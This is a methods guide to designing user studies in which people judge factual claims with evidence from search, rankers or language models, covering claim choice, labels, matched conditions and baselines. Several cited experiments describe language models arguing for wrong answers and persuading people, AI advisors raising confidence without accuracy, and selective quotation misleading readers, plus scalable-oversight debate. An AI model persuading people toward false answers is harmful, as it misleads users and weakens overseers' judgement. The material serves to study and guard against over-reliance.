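# Designing user studies of human judgement of claims with AI-supplied evidence

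## What these studies measure and how one is put together

In a user study of human judgement with AI-supplied evidence, people read factual claims, look at evidence that a computer system has chosen or written, and decide whether each claim is true. The researchers already know which claims are true, so they can compare how often people are right with the evidence and how often other people are right without it. The evidence might come from a search engine, a program that ranks passages, or a language model such as ChatGPT. It may help people reach the right answer, mislead them, or make them much more confident without changing their accuracy.

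Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, ran a study of this kind with 80 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Each crowdworker checked 20 claims from a collection of sentences based on Wikipedia and written to fool other people. One group saw only the claims and got 59% of them right. A second group also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia and got 73% right. A third saw the claims with a short text by ChatGPT that judged each claim and explained why, and got 74% right. A fourth group saw ChatGPT's arguments for both sides, and a fifth saw both the Wikipedia paragraphs and ChatGPT's explanation.

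### The parts of a study

The *judge* is the person who decides whether a claim is true, and the *verdict* is that decision. The *ground truth* is the answer the researchers count as correct. The *evidence system* is whatever chooses the evidence a judge sees. A *condition* is a version of the task, and the *baseline* is the condition against which the researchers measure help, usually the claim with no evidence. An *explanation* is text a model writes to say why a claim is true or false, as opposed to passages quoted from a source.

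Papers use different terms for the judge, the ground truth and the evidence system. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) calls the judges "raters" and the ground truth "golden labels". *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) calls the judge a "quiz taker" and the evidence system a "persuader".

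Along with the verdict, researchers usually record the judge's confidence in it and how long the judge took. Time matters because two conditions can lead to equally accurate verdicts but require very different amounts of effort. In Si and colleagues' study, judges took about two and a half minutes per claim with the Wikipedia paragraphs and about one minute with ChatGPT's explanations, with practically the same accuracy.

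Suppose a team wants to know whether people check claims better with ranked passages or with a language model's argument. The team has 120 claims, 60 true and 60 false, and three conditions. In the baseline, judges see only the claim. In condition A, they also see passages that a ranker has ordered by relevance to the claim. In condition B, they see the claim and an argument from a language model, which first decides whether the claim is true and then argues for its verdict.

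Each condition has 84 judges, and each judge assesses 20 of the 120 claims. That makes 84 × 20 = 1,680 judgements per condition, or 1,680 ÷ 120 = 14 per claim. Over the three conditions, the team needs 252 people and collects 5,040 judgements. The number of judges depends on how small a difference the team wants to detect. Si and colleagues ran a similarly structured study with 16 judges in each of five conditions, and so collected 1,600 judgements (their paper prints 1,500, a multiplication error).

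### One trial, from the screen to the data

A trial is one judge's decision about one claim. For example, Si and colleagues used the claim that Joe Torre led the New York Yankees to four World Series championships and that his 2,326 wins rank him third among all Major League Baseball managers. The claim is false because Torre ranks fifth. When they told ChatGPT to argue that the claim was true, it produced a fluent paragraph that cited Wikipedia, gave the years Torre managed the Yankees, and repeated that he ranks third.

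Suppose the model in condition B of the invented study decides that the claim is true and writes that same paragraph. The judge's screen shows the claim at the top, the model's verdict and paragraph beneath it, and then two buttons, "true" and "false", with a place to enter confidence. Nothing on the screen gives away the ground truth. This judge knows little about baseball, finds the paragraph convincing, presses "true", enters 80% and moves on after 64 seconds. The trial leaves one row in the data file:

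| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Judge | 131 |
| Condition | B |
| Claim | 47 |
| Place in the judge's sequence | 6 of 20 |
| Ground truth | false |
| System's verdict | true |
| Judge's verdict | true |
| Correct (1 = yes, 0 = no) | 0 |
| Confidence | 80% |
| Seconds | 64 |

The judge supplies only the verdict, the confidence and the time, and the team fills in the rest from its own records. One row per trial is a common format outside this field too. *Prior Knowledge Norms for Naming Country Outlines*, a public dataset from an experiment in which people name countries from their outlines, uses it, with columns for the participant, the item, the response, its correctness and the response time. Keeping the rows, and not just an average for each judge, lets the team later use the column for the system's verdict to separate the trials on which the model was right from those on which it was wrong.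 An average over each judge's 20 claims combines the two kinds of trial, and they can't be separated afterwards.

Real studies often show participants more than this. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) presented each claim with an AI system's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, an explanation, and two evidence documents in boxes that stayed closed until the participant clicked on them. They recorded which boxes people opened, which sources of information people said they had used, and how useful people found the explanation. Other researchers collect two verdicts per trial. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 before they saw any argument, and for both again afterwards. The invented study collects one verdict per trial,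 so it can detect an effect of the evidence only by comparing groups of judges.

### Relevance, persuasion and accuracy

Evidence can be relevant to a claim, persuade judges, or make their verdicts more accurate. People often mistake results on one of these for results on another.

Relevance is a relation between evidence and a claim, so researchers can measure it without recruiting judges, but relevant evidence does not always help someone judge the claim. Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, give the example of a claim that *Telos* is an album by a band from New York City. One sentence in the evidence identifies the band as Forevermore, and another says it formed in Indianapolis. Both sentences are relevant, but neither refutes the claim by itself, and a further sentence that names the band again adds nothing. The same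 problem arises when software gives the verdict. *From Relevance to Utility* (2023) reports that passages a system retrieves as probably relevant do not always help with verification, and that some of them conflict.

In Si and colleagues' study, the Wikipedia paragraphs contained at least one of the necessary sentences for 93% of the claims and all the necessary sentences for 81.5%. Judges who read those paragraphs were right 73% of the time, so even a strict retrieval score can be well above readers' accuracy. Alt and colleagues tested two evidence systems on people and found that 94% of verdicts were correct with one and 74% with the other. Most of that gap came from people choosing "can't decide" (5% with the first system and 23% with the second), and wrong verdicts were rare with both. The figures are rough because the study had five participants, but they suggest that incomplete evidence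 left people undecided more often than it misled them.

Asking judges whether the evidence was useful does not settle the matter either, because their ratings are opinions about the evidence. In *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025), crowdworkers rated most of the evidence "very useful" or "extremely useful", whether they had read it in full or in a language model's summary. The judge who believed the paragraph about Torre might well have rated it just as highly.

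Evidence persuades judges when it moves them towards the answer it favours, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose ten judges see the Torre claim alone and six of them correctly call it false. Ten other judges read the model's paragraph, and eight of them call the claim true. The paragraph has persuaded people, since 80% of those who read it side with it, compared with 40% of those who didn't. Accuracy has dropped from 60% to 20%.

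Liu and colleagues measured both agreement with a persuader and accuracy in one experiment. The persuaders, either people with a cash incentive or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chatted with quiz takers and argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Quiz takers sided with Claude 67.5% of the time and with the human persuaders 59.9% of the time. Quiz takers working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. They got 82.4% right when Claude argued for the right answers and 55.1% right when it argued for the wrong ones. Human persuaders changed accuracy less in both directions.

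In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 students discussed reasoning questions with an AI advisor. In the final conversation, the advisor always argued against the student's initial answer. It persuaded the student 79% of the time. Average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy fell from 51% to 47%.

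Of every 100 students, about 51 started with the right answer, so the advisor argued for a wrong one. It persuaded 82% of them, leaving about 9 still right. The other 49 started with a wrong answer, and the advisor persuaded 76% of them, about 37, to switch to the right one. About 46 were therefore right at the end, close to the reported figure. The advisor was right only about half the time by design, so the experiment doesn't estimate how chatbots affect accuracy in ordinary use. It does show that a very high rate of persuasion and a large rise in confidence can occur without any gain in accuracy.

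*Over-reliance* is when judges follow a system that is wrong and so do worse than they would have done without it. *Under-reliance* is when they fail to benefit from a system that is right. Si and colleagues found clear over-reliance on ChatGPT's explanations. On claims where the explanation reached the wrong verdict, judges who read it were right 35% of the time, against 49% for judges with no evidence. On the remaining claims, the explanation raised accuracy from 61% to 87%. The drop on the first group of claims is not visible in the overall accuracy of 74%.

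A study can detect over-reliance only if the AI supplying the evidence is sometimes wrong. In the fact-checking task of *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), the AI always gave the correct answer, which let the researchers vary its tone and level of detail without AI errors affecting the results. This is a sensible design for studying belief change, but because the AI was always right, the task cannot show whether people would also have followed it when it was wrong.

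### Where the design comes from and who uses it

These studies take much of their method from research on automated fact-checking, where computer scientists had built large collections of claims with known answers to test software. Si and colleagues argue that what matters in practice is how accurate a person is with the software's help. Measuring this requires the same claims and answers, along with people to judge the claims.

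Psychologists study advice-taking with an experimental set-up called the judge-advisor system, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced, according to *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*. The judge makes an estimate, hears an advisor's estimate, and may then revise. A judge who puts the distance between two cities at 400 kilometres, hears 500 and settles on 440 has moved 40% of the way, a share called the weight of advice. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets and found that people moved 32% of the way towards the advisor's estimate when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Researchers have since put AI aids in the advisor's place, as *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes. The weight of advice measures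 persuasion, so it can be high even when the advisor's estimate is bad.

A more recent source is AI safety research on *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Such a supervisor cannot check an answer directly and has to judge it from what AI systems provide. In *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge; in *consultancy*, one model argues for an assigned answer. (Condition B of the invented study is close to consultancy, except that its model picks its own side.) Carro and colleagues found that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged. The judge can also be a language model, called a *model judge*, and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compares people and models in that role.

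The people who use the results mostly have to decide what to show users. Designers of fact-checking tools must choose between source passages, an explanation and a bare verdict. Liu and colleagues also have in mind policymakers, who need to know how far language models can push people towards false answers.

AI developers face the design question with their own staff and contractors, who rate the factual accuracy of model output. Jain and colleagues tested several versions of an AI assistant for such raters on 280 sentences for which the assistant had low confidence. Raters who saw its search results and quoted evidence were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for raters without help. Raters who also saw the assistant's reasoning and judgement did worse than raters without help when that judgement was wrong.

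## Choosing the claims and settling which are true

The team in the invented study needs 120 claims, but many sentences that look like claims are unusable. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, pooled examples from 14 collections that researchers had built for testing fact-checking software. They had a language model read each statement by itself, and discarded about 42% of the examples because the model found the statement ambiguous or impossible to verify. One discarded statement was about whether "this" counts as overpopulation but didn't say what "this" was, so no judge could be right or wrong about it, whatever evidence came with it.

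### What a usable claim needs

Someone has to be able to check whether each claim is true, but judges should find it hard to tell without evidence. The wording mustn't give the answer away, and the answer has to stay the same until the last judge has finished.

Difficulty matters because evidence can't help people who already know the answer. Carro and colleagues therefore wrote statements about scientific and technological developments that few people follow, such as the 3D printing of human organs. Their judges chose between a true and a false statement, and before reading any arguments they were right 48.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. However, people hold weak opinions on such topics. Testing whether evidence can move people with firm beliefs requires familiar topics, and many of those, such as party politics, have no agreed answer to score against.

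The Torre claim shows that a claim's stability can depend on small details. Torre has retired, so his rank can only fall. The false claim that he ranks third will stay false, but a true claim that he ranks fifth would become false as soon as another manager passed his 2,326 wins.

Strict screening removes many claims. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used GPT-4o to screen claims against six criteria. Besides meeting the requirements above, a claim had to resemble those that real fact-checkers face, and people's existing beliefs had to be likely to affect their first reaction to it. The researchers then sorted the remaining claims by hand and ended up with 121 from a collection of 1,504.

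### Where the claims come from

Si and colleagues took their claims from FoolMeTwice, a collection of 12,968 claims that Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues gathered through an online game (*Fool Me Twice*, 2021). Each player got a random Wikipedia page and wrote a true or false claim from it. Other players then saw two claims and had to pick the false one before time ran out. They could give up points to see evidence. The writer earned points only if these players found the right answer but needed time or evidence to do it. This rewarded writing claims that were hard but solvable.

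To test whether the wording of the claims gave away the answer, Eisenschlos and colleagues trained a classifier that saw the claims without any evidence. It was right 61.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The same kind of classifier was right 79.1% of the time on FEVER, an older collection of claims that crowdworkers wrote from Wikipedia sentences.

The weakness of FoolMeTwice is that its claims are hard partly because of the game. Some are hard because the writer disguised a plain fact in odd phrasing, or because they require working out which of two events came first. The collection also leaves out claims that mislead through framing, which are common in real misinformation. Another problem is that Wikipedia changes. When Eisenschlos and colleagues looked for the evidence in an older copy, they set aside 1,598 examples because no passage matched closely enough. A team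 that uses these claims should save a copy of the pages and check the answers against it.

Professional fact-checkers supply more realistic claims. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) introduces DRUID, a dataset of 1,329 claims from sources such as PolitiFact, with evidence from the web. For 451 of the claims, the evidence conflicts, with at least one document supporting the claim and at least one refuting it. A more serious problem for a user study is that an evidence system that searches the web may find the fact-checker's own article, and judges would then be copying a published verdict. Hagström and colleagues reduced this problem by trying to include at least two pieces of evidence per claim that predate the fact-check. Warren and colleagues, who used eight DRUID claims, showed fixed documents inside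 the study, partly so that nobody could edit or remove them while it was running.

For scientific claims, researchers can compare news reports with the papers behind them. For *Check-COVID*, the collection of 1,504 claims behind the debate study, Wang, Harwood and colleagues (2023) had eight graduate students label claims from news articles against the abstracts of journal papers. The students produced the false claims by rewriting true ones. For example, they changed a claim that cloth masks protect much less well than medical masks to say that they protect just as well. Wang and colleagues asked the students to avoid "not" and "no", with partial success. Among the claims that the students worded themselves, one of these words appears in 32% of the refuted claims and 10% of the supported ones. A judge who knew nothing about COVID-19 could call every claim with "not" or "no" false and every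 other claim true. On an even mix of supported and refuted claims, this judge would be right 61% of the time (the average of 32% and 90%). Si and colleagues' judges scored about the same on that study's claims when they had no evidence. Scientific labels can also go out of date when later studies contradict an abstract.

The model's real output is the natural source of claims for a study of how people cope with a language model's own mistakes, but finding enough false sentences is difficult. In *Verify with Caution* (2025), the error rate on a set of news articles was 0.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 13.5% for a small Llama 2 model. If those rates hold sentence by sentence, the invented team would have to check 7,500 sentences from the first model to find 60 false ones, or about 440 from the second. Both models are old, and the errors of one model may not resemble those of the next. Low-confidence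 sentences, like those Jain and colleagues used, are harder to judge, but the results then apply only to sentences of that kind.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had a model extract 15 answers from three articles on wildlife conservation, and all 15 were accurate. To get false answers, they ran the prompt again with an instruction to give "plausible but incorrect answers", then edited the results to match the true answers in format and level of detail.

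Editing of this kind matters because judges can pick up on style. In one published pair, the false answer has 25 words and the true one has 13. In another, the true answer has 20 words and the false one has 11. Length doesn't help judges when it varies in both directions, but if the false answers were longer in most pairs, people could score well without reading the articles. A team can check this easily by comparing the true and false claims on length, negations and the number of specific figures.

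Even well-disguised falsehoods that a model writes on request may differ from the errors models make by accident. One requested falsehood moved a study from Scotland to Canada, and another replaced camera traps with drones. A model that misreads an article is probably more likely to confuse two numbers in it. If people detect requested falsehoods well, that is therefore weak evidence that they would catch accidental errors.

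The invented team uses FoolMeTwice because it wants claims that are hard to judge without evidence and needs a fixed set of pages for its ranker to search.

### Trying the claims out first

People can't easily tell how hard a claim is by reading it, especially if they know the answer. Researchers usually run a pilot, in which people who won't take part in the main study judge the claims without evidence. For their experiments on trust, Jones and colleagues wrote 30 two-option questions and piloted them on 90 students, whose mean accuracy was 47% and mean confidence was 64%. Accuracy was between 38% and 58% on half of the questions, but ranged from 19% to 88% across all 30.

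The easiest question was whether a typical person is more likely to win the Powerball lottery or to die on a one-mile drive to buy the ticket. Since 88% of students got it right, evidence could add at most 12 percentage points. Questions like this take up judges' time and show little about how the conditions differ, so a team should drop most of them.

Students scored 19% on the hardest question, which was about what happens to the water level in a swimming pool when someone in a canoe moves a rock from the canoe into the pool. The level goes down, but most students thought it would go up. Guessing between two options would give a score of about 50%, so a score of 19% means that most students shared the same mistake.

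The first step with such an item is to check the answer key. Eisenschlos and colleagues examined the 25 claims with the lowest estimated accuracy among their players, found three incorrect examples, and removed them. If the key is right, as it is for the canoe, I would treat the item as a real misconception and keep it, because correcting misconceptions is a large part of what evidence is for. But a set made up mostly of such items would make any accurate evidence system look more helpful than it would be in ordinary use.

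Some faults don't show up in the accuracy figures. In another of the 30 questions, someone drops a quarter and a second coin, which is either a quarter or a penny, into a river. The person fishes out a quarter, and the question is how likely the coin still in the river is to be a quarter too. The official answer of 2/3 relies on an assumption missing from the question, that the second coin was equally likely to be either kind. Asking pilot judges to explain their answers is a good way to find such problems, and the team should rewrite or drop the affected items.

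A pilot also needs enough people to show which claims to choose. If true accuracy on a claim is 50%, the claim will usually score between 40% and 60% with 90 people, but could easily score anywhere from 20% to 80% with ten. Even in a large pilot, some of the lowest scores are partly bad luck, and those claims will tend to score higher the next time, so the main study still needs its own baseline condition. The team should also choose its claims before it sees how judges do with each evidence system. Otherwise it could, even by accident, keep the claims that favour one of them.

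### How many of the claims should be true

With 60 true and 60 false claims, a judge who always answers "true" scores 50%, so a score well above that shows some ability to tell the two apart. Accuracy is harder to interpret when the set is uneven. The COVID-19 debate researchers also tested model judges on 146 true and 37 false claims about climate, where always answering "true" would score about 80%.

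An even split also produces as many judgements on false claims as on true ones, 840 of each per condition in the invented study. If only 5% of the claims were false, there would be six false claims, and each judge would see about one. The team would then have only 84 judgements per condition from which to learn whether people catch false claims.

The objection to an even split is that people who notice that half the claims are false will probably become unusually suspicious, whereas people who see one false claim in twenty have little reason to keep checking closely. But no single share is realistic everywhere. Most claims on fact-checking sites are false, so Hagström and colleagues had to adjust their sampling to get more true ones, while errors were rare in the model outputs above. Irons and colleagues made 30% of the answers false, a share between these two cases, and compared how often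 people accepted an answer with the 70% that were correct. An acceptance rate far from 70% is a sign that people are misjudging answers, but a rate of exactly 70% is weak evidence that they are judging well, because they may be accepting the wrong answers.

Researchers can partly correct for this by weighting accuracy on true and false claims by how common each is in the setting of interest. If judges are right on 80% of true claims and 70% of false ones, their accuracy is 75% on an even split and 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 70% = 79% where nine claims in ten are true. This assumes that people would judge each claim the same way in both settings, but their habits may differ. I would use an even split for the main study and, if realistic habits matter, run a smaller study with a realistic share of true claims.

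Telling judges what share of the claims are true changes how they should answer. Suppose the evidence on a claim favours "false" by four to one. A judge who expects equal numbers of true and false claims should answer "false". If the same judge knows that 90% of the claims are true, the starting odds are nine to one in favour of "true". The evidence reduces them to nine to four, so the judge should still answer "true". The judge reads the evidence equally well in both cases, but knowing the share changes the judge's *response bias*, the inclination to say "true" regardless of the claim.

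Another drawback of announcing an even split is that judges can count their answers and use the total to guess the rest. Someone who has answered "true" ten times in the first 14 claims may decide that the other six must be false. Players of the FoolMeTwice game always knew that exactly one of their two claims was false, so they could compare the two. Their success rate of about 80% is therefore a poor guide to how well people judge single claims. The invented team tells judges only that some claims are true and some are false, in the same words in every condition.

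### Who decides what is true

A team that borrows claims along with their labels also inherits any mistakes in those labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes how wrong labels pass from one benchmark into later ones after researchers have stopped questioning them. The most common cause of wrong labels in that audit was the way people had constructed the items. For example, when someone deliberately inserts an error into an answer, the construction rule labels that answer wrong even if it isn't clearly worse than the alternative.

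For example, one of the statements that Carro and colleagues wrote to be false is that the United States put public money into research on supersonic airliners in the 1970s and later decided they were not viable. The US government did fund a supersonic airliner, the Boeing 2707, until Congress stopped the money in 1971, so a well-informed judge could reasonably call the statement partly true. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that no domain experts checked their statements.

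Having several people check each claim helps, but it takes time and some disputes are never resolved. Seo and colleagues carried out one of the more careful audits, on the 1,749 examples left after filtering. They collected verdicts from four language models and selected the examples where at least one verdict differed from the original label. Three model judges then examined the reasoning behind those differences, and 344 examples passed. Two people reviewed each of these and recorded whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about the example was debatable.

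The two reviewers agreed only 52.4% of the time at first. After a second round to remove slips, Seo and colleagues concluded that 117 examples (6.7%) had the wrong label and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, the answer depended on knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. Both figures are probably too low, because nobody reviewed the examples on which all four models agreed with the label. After the corrections, a specialised fact-checking model fell from second place to fifth among nine.

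With only 120 claims, the invented team can have people check every one. Reviewing an example took Seo and colleagues' annotators about four minutes, so two independent labellers would need about 16 hours in total. A third person can settle disagreements, and the team should replace any claim the three still can't agree on after discussion. Language models can help to find suspicious labels, but a model that helped to correct the labels has an unfair advantage if the team later compares its verdicts with people's. Seo and colleagues left their four models out of the ranking for this reason.

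Reducing labels with more than two values to true or false causes a different kind of error. Researchers often count "unsupported" or "disputed" claims as "false" to simplify the task, but this changes the question. Seo and colleagues merged statements that a document contradicts with statements it merely fails to support. That is reasonable if the question is whether the document supports the statement, but not if the question is whether the statement is true. A page about Torre's years with the Yankees may not mention his birthplace, but a correct sentence about where he was born is still true.

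The problem is more acute in Check-COVID, where the 495 "not enough information" items are mostly ordinary claims that Wang and colleagues paired with an irrelevant sentence from the same abstract. Many of these claims are true. If half of them are, labelling the whole group "false" would mislabel about 250 true claims, which would make up a quarter of the "false" category.

In DRUID, Hagström and colleagues counted the verdicts "misleading" and "flawed reasoning" as false. A misleading claim can be accurate word for word, so a judge who confirms the words and answers "true" is marked wrong. This scoring could favour one evidence system over another, since a ranker may find the passage that matches the words while a language model explains the missing context. It is safer to leave such claims out, or to add a third answer and tell judges what it means.

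### What wrong labels do to the results

Some wrong labels will remain after all this, and their effect is easy to calculate in the simplest case. Let *a* be the share of verdicts that are really right and *e* the share of labels that are wrong. The data file counts a verdict as correct when the verdict and the label are both right, or when both are wrong. If mistakes by judges and mistakes in labels are unrelated, the measured accuracy is

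*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

If 5% of labels are wrong, which is six of the 120 claims, a true accuracy of 75% is measured as 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 72.5%. Differences between conditions are multiplied by 1 − 2*e*, where *e* is the share of wrong labels, so a true difference of 6 points is measured as 5.4. At the 6.7% that Seo and colleagues found, it would be 5.2. A team that knows *e* can correct the measured accuracy by subtracting *e* and dividing the result by 1 − 2*e*, but the extra noise remains.

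Losing half a point is tolerable, but labelling mistakes are more dangerous when an evidence system shares them, for example because it relies on the same faulty source as the labellers. Suppose judges in conditions A and B are both right 75% of the time on the 114 correctly labelled claims. On the six mislabelled claims, judges in condition A are also right 75% of the time, but the argument in condition B repeats the labellers' mistake and only 10% of judges are right. True accuracy is then 75% in A and 71.75% in B. Measured against the faulty labels, accuracy is 72.5% in A and 75.75% in B, so the worse system appears better by more than three points. Recruiting more judges would only make the team more confident in the wrong result. The labellers should therefore check each claim against at least one source that neither evidence system uses.

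## Building the evidence conditions

The invented team now has its claims. For each one, it needs ranked passages for condition A and a language model's argument for condition B. If the passages are longer or easier to read than the arguments, the team can't conclude that the ranker supplied better evidence just because judges do better in A.

In the cleanest comparison, two systems search the same pages and each pick three sentences per claim, and judges see the sentences in the same box without knowing which system picked them. Any difference in accuracy then comes from the choice of sentences. Conditions A and B differ in more than this, because one system quotes and the other writes its own text, but the team can still remove many of the other differences.

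### Keeping everything else the same

Both systems must cover all 120 claims, which makes 240 displays. A system will sometimes fail, for example because the ranker finds nothing or the model gives no verdict. Dropping the claim from that condition alone would leave the condition with a different and probably easier set of claims. The team can either replace the claim in all three conditions or show judges the failure as a user would see it. Showing the failure is better if failures are common, since replacing the claims would hide a weakness of the system.

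Length is the most obvious difference to control. In an experiment by Jain and colleagues, raters who saw two AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts were right 64.9% of the time, the lowest score of the ten conditions. But this display also had twice as much text as the next longest, so the raters may have stopped reading, and we can learn little from the result about whether opposing arguments help.

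Detail and tone matter too. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* used six versions of each AI answer. The less detailed versions had one citation, one key fact and at most one statistic, and the more detailed versions had at least two of each. A language model then rewrote the answers in a hedged or an emphatic tone without changing the content. Detailed answers in a neutral tone changed beliefs most. Emphatic answers also moved people towards the AI's position, but fewer people changed sides. A few phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "undoubtedly" can therefore change a text's effect even when its content stays the same.

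A team can count the words, citations, statistics and hedges in its displays and compare the averages between conditions. Warren and colleagues went further and edited their model's explanations so that explanations for the same claim had the same structure and similar lengths. Their control group saw a sentence restating the AI's verdict and certainty instead of an empty explanation box.

Matching the conditions too closely can remove the difference a team wants to study. Si and colleagues' judges worked much faster with explanations than with passages, and this time saving is a large part of an explanation's value to users. Cutting passages to the length of an explanation could also remove the sentence that settles the claim. A team deciding which finished product to give people should keep each system's output in its natural form and record how long judges take. If the team instead wants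 to know which system chooses better evidence, it should match the lengths. The invented team is closer to the second case, so it allows about 150 words per claim in both conditions.

The team also generates all the evidence before the study starts. Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so if the software called the model live, the 14 judges of a claim in condition B might read 14 different arguments. With stored outputs, they all read the same one, and the team can check it beforehand for broken formatting or phrases that identify the system. However, judges can't ask follow-up questions, as many people would with a real chatbot.

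The team needs a fixed rule for choosing the stored output, because picking the most impressive one by hand would make the model look better than it is. Jain and colleagues sampled their model 50 times per sentence, discarded outputs with formatting errors, and found the most common verdict among the rest. From the outputs with that verdict, they showed raters the one that a separate scoring model rated highest. This rule is reasonable, but it means they tested the model and the rule together, and the combination is probably better than a single ordinary answer. The invented team keeps the first output that meets the word limit.

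Finally, judges should not know which system they are looking at. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 people comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as defending a practice because it is traditional. Each participant saw either no labels or the same label on every comment, attributing it to a human, an AI or both. In fact, people had written all the comments with AI help.

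Participants rated how logical each comment was on a five-point scale. Comments with fallacies averaged 3.35 under the "human" label, 2.53 under the "AI" label and 2.40 with no label, while sound comments got similar ratings in every group. The label mattered most for bad arguments, which is a serious problem for a study of AI-supplied evidence because those are the trials that reveal over-reliance.

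People can still guess the source when its name is left out, and many judges will think a chatbot wrote a fluent paragraph that argues for a verdict. The team can give the same notice in both conditions, saying that a computer system selected or wrote the text and that the text may contain mistakes.

### What to compare the evidence with

An early experiment shows how much the choice of comparison matters. In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) built programs to win arguments using only quotations. They used RACE and DREAM, two collections of English exams in which Chinese students answer multiple-choice questions about a passage.

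Perez and colleagues first trained a language model to answer the questions. This model judge gave each answer option a probability. They then assigned a program, which they called an agent, to each option. The agent's task was to find the sentence in the passage that would make the model judge most confident in that option if it saw the sentence instead of the whole passage. In the simplest version, the agent tried every sentence and kept the best one. To pick several, it repeated the search with the earlier choices in place. At each step, the agent for option *i* chose the sentence *s* that maximised

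*p*(*i* | *E* + *s*, *Q*, *A*),

where *E* is the set of sentences already chosen, *Q* is the question, *A* is the list of options and *p* is the model judge's probability. Other agents learned to predict a sentence's effect without trying it on the model judge. None of the agents needed to know the right answer.

One passage was about fires, and the question was what causes many big fires. The options were cigarettes, dry grass, fires that start by themselves, and people's carelessness. When people read only the sentence one agent had chosen, they picked that agent's option. When they read all four agents' sentences together, they correctly picked carelessness.

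Across 100 RACE questions, people who saw no sentence chose each wrong option 15.8% of the time on average. After reading one sentence picked by the most persuasive agent, they chose the wrong option it supported 31.1% of the time. Sentences that people had picked for the same purpose were about as persuasive, at 30.4%. So a system can mislead readers just by quoting a real source selectively. Arguing for the right option was still easier. When the same agent did so, 74.6% of people chose that option, compared with 52.5% without a sentence.

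Perez and colleagues then tested how accurately people answered when they read one sentence chosen by each agent. This came to about three sentences out of 18 on RACE and two out of 12 on DREAM. Other people read similar amounts of text chosen in other ways.

| What people read | Correct on RACE | Correct on DREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 52.5% | 43.3% |
| First few sentences of the passage | 61.8% | 68.5% |
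| Sentences most similar to the question | 69.7% | 79.1% |
| Sentences chosen by the best agents | 73.2% | 83.8% |
| Sentences chosen by people | 73.5% | 82.3% |
| Whole passage | 82.3% | 93.0% |

The score without a passage measures what people already know or can infer from the wording. RACE questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%, but people scored 52.5% without the passage. If a team used 25% as its baseline, it would credit the evidence with 27.5 points that people could score without it.

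On RACE, the best agents' selections produced a gain of 20.7 points over the no-passage condition. The opening sentences of the passage, which nobody had selected for the question, produced a gain of 9.3 points, so the agents' selection accounts for at most 11.4 points. Sentences with wording similar to the question's were only 3.5 points behind the best agents' selections. With 500 answers per condition, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

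The table also overstates the agents' performance, because it shows only the best of eight on each exam. The average over all eight is 69.8% on RACE and 77.8% on DREAM, no better than the result for the sentences most similar to the question. The agents that tied for best on RACE used simple word matching, not a neural model judge. The models are small and date from 2019, so a current model would surely pick better sentences. The experiment is worth remembering because it had enough comparison conditions to show where the gains came from.

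Evidence chosen by people shows how well judges can do with a given length of evidence. The best agents' selections worked as well as people's, so judges probably did worse with them than with the whole passage because they saw so few sentences, not because the agents chose badly. Showing other judges the whole passage measures how much is lost by selecting. Here, judges who saw selected evidence scored about nine points lower but read less than a fifth of the text. With much longer sources, selected evidence could match or even beat the full text, since few judges will read 40 pages to check one claim.

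In the invented study, a related-text condition could show judges a passage from the right Wikipedia page that doesn't bear on the claim. For the Torre claim, this might be a paragraph about his playing career. If judges did as well with these passages as with the ranker's, the ranking would not be helping them, even if both groups beat the baseline.

However, useless evidence is not a neutral control. Baiyere, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Fake News and True News Assessment*, tested how people judge news claims given evidence without a verdict. Some participants read curated evidence, a fact-checker's summary with the final rating removed. Others read uncurated evidence, the raw results of a web search for the claim. Curated evidence improved accuracy by six to seven percentage points, according to the Smith School of Business, where Baiyere works.

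A third experiment sorted individual pieces of evidence into helpful, merely related and irrelevant. Helpful items improved people's judgements, but related and irrelevant items could make people worse at recognising true claims. Smith School of Business' *Can This New Way to Fight Misinformation Work?* reports that such evidence made people more doubtful. A likely reason is that people who look for support in a text and find none take this as a sign that the claim is false.

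Overall accuracy can hide the effect of irrelevant passages. Suppose that without evidence judges are right on 65% of true claims and 55% of false ones, and that irrelevant passages make them answer "false" ten percentage points more often on both. They are then right on 55% of true claims and 65% of false ones. If half the claims are true, accuracy is 60% with or without the passages, even though the passages changed one answer in ten. The team should therefore report results for true and false claims separately. It should also keep the no-evidence baseline even if it adds a condition with related passages, because judges who do better with a system's evidence than with bad evidence may still do no better than they would with none.

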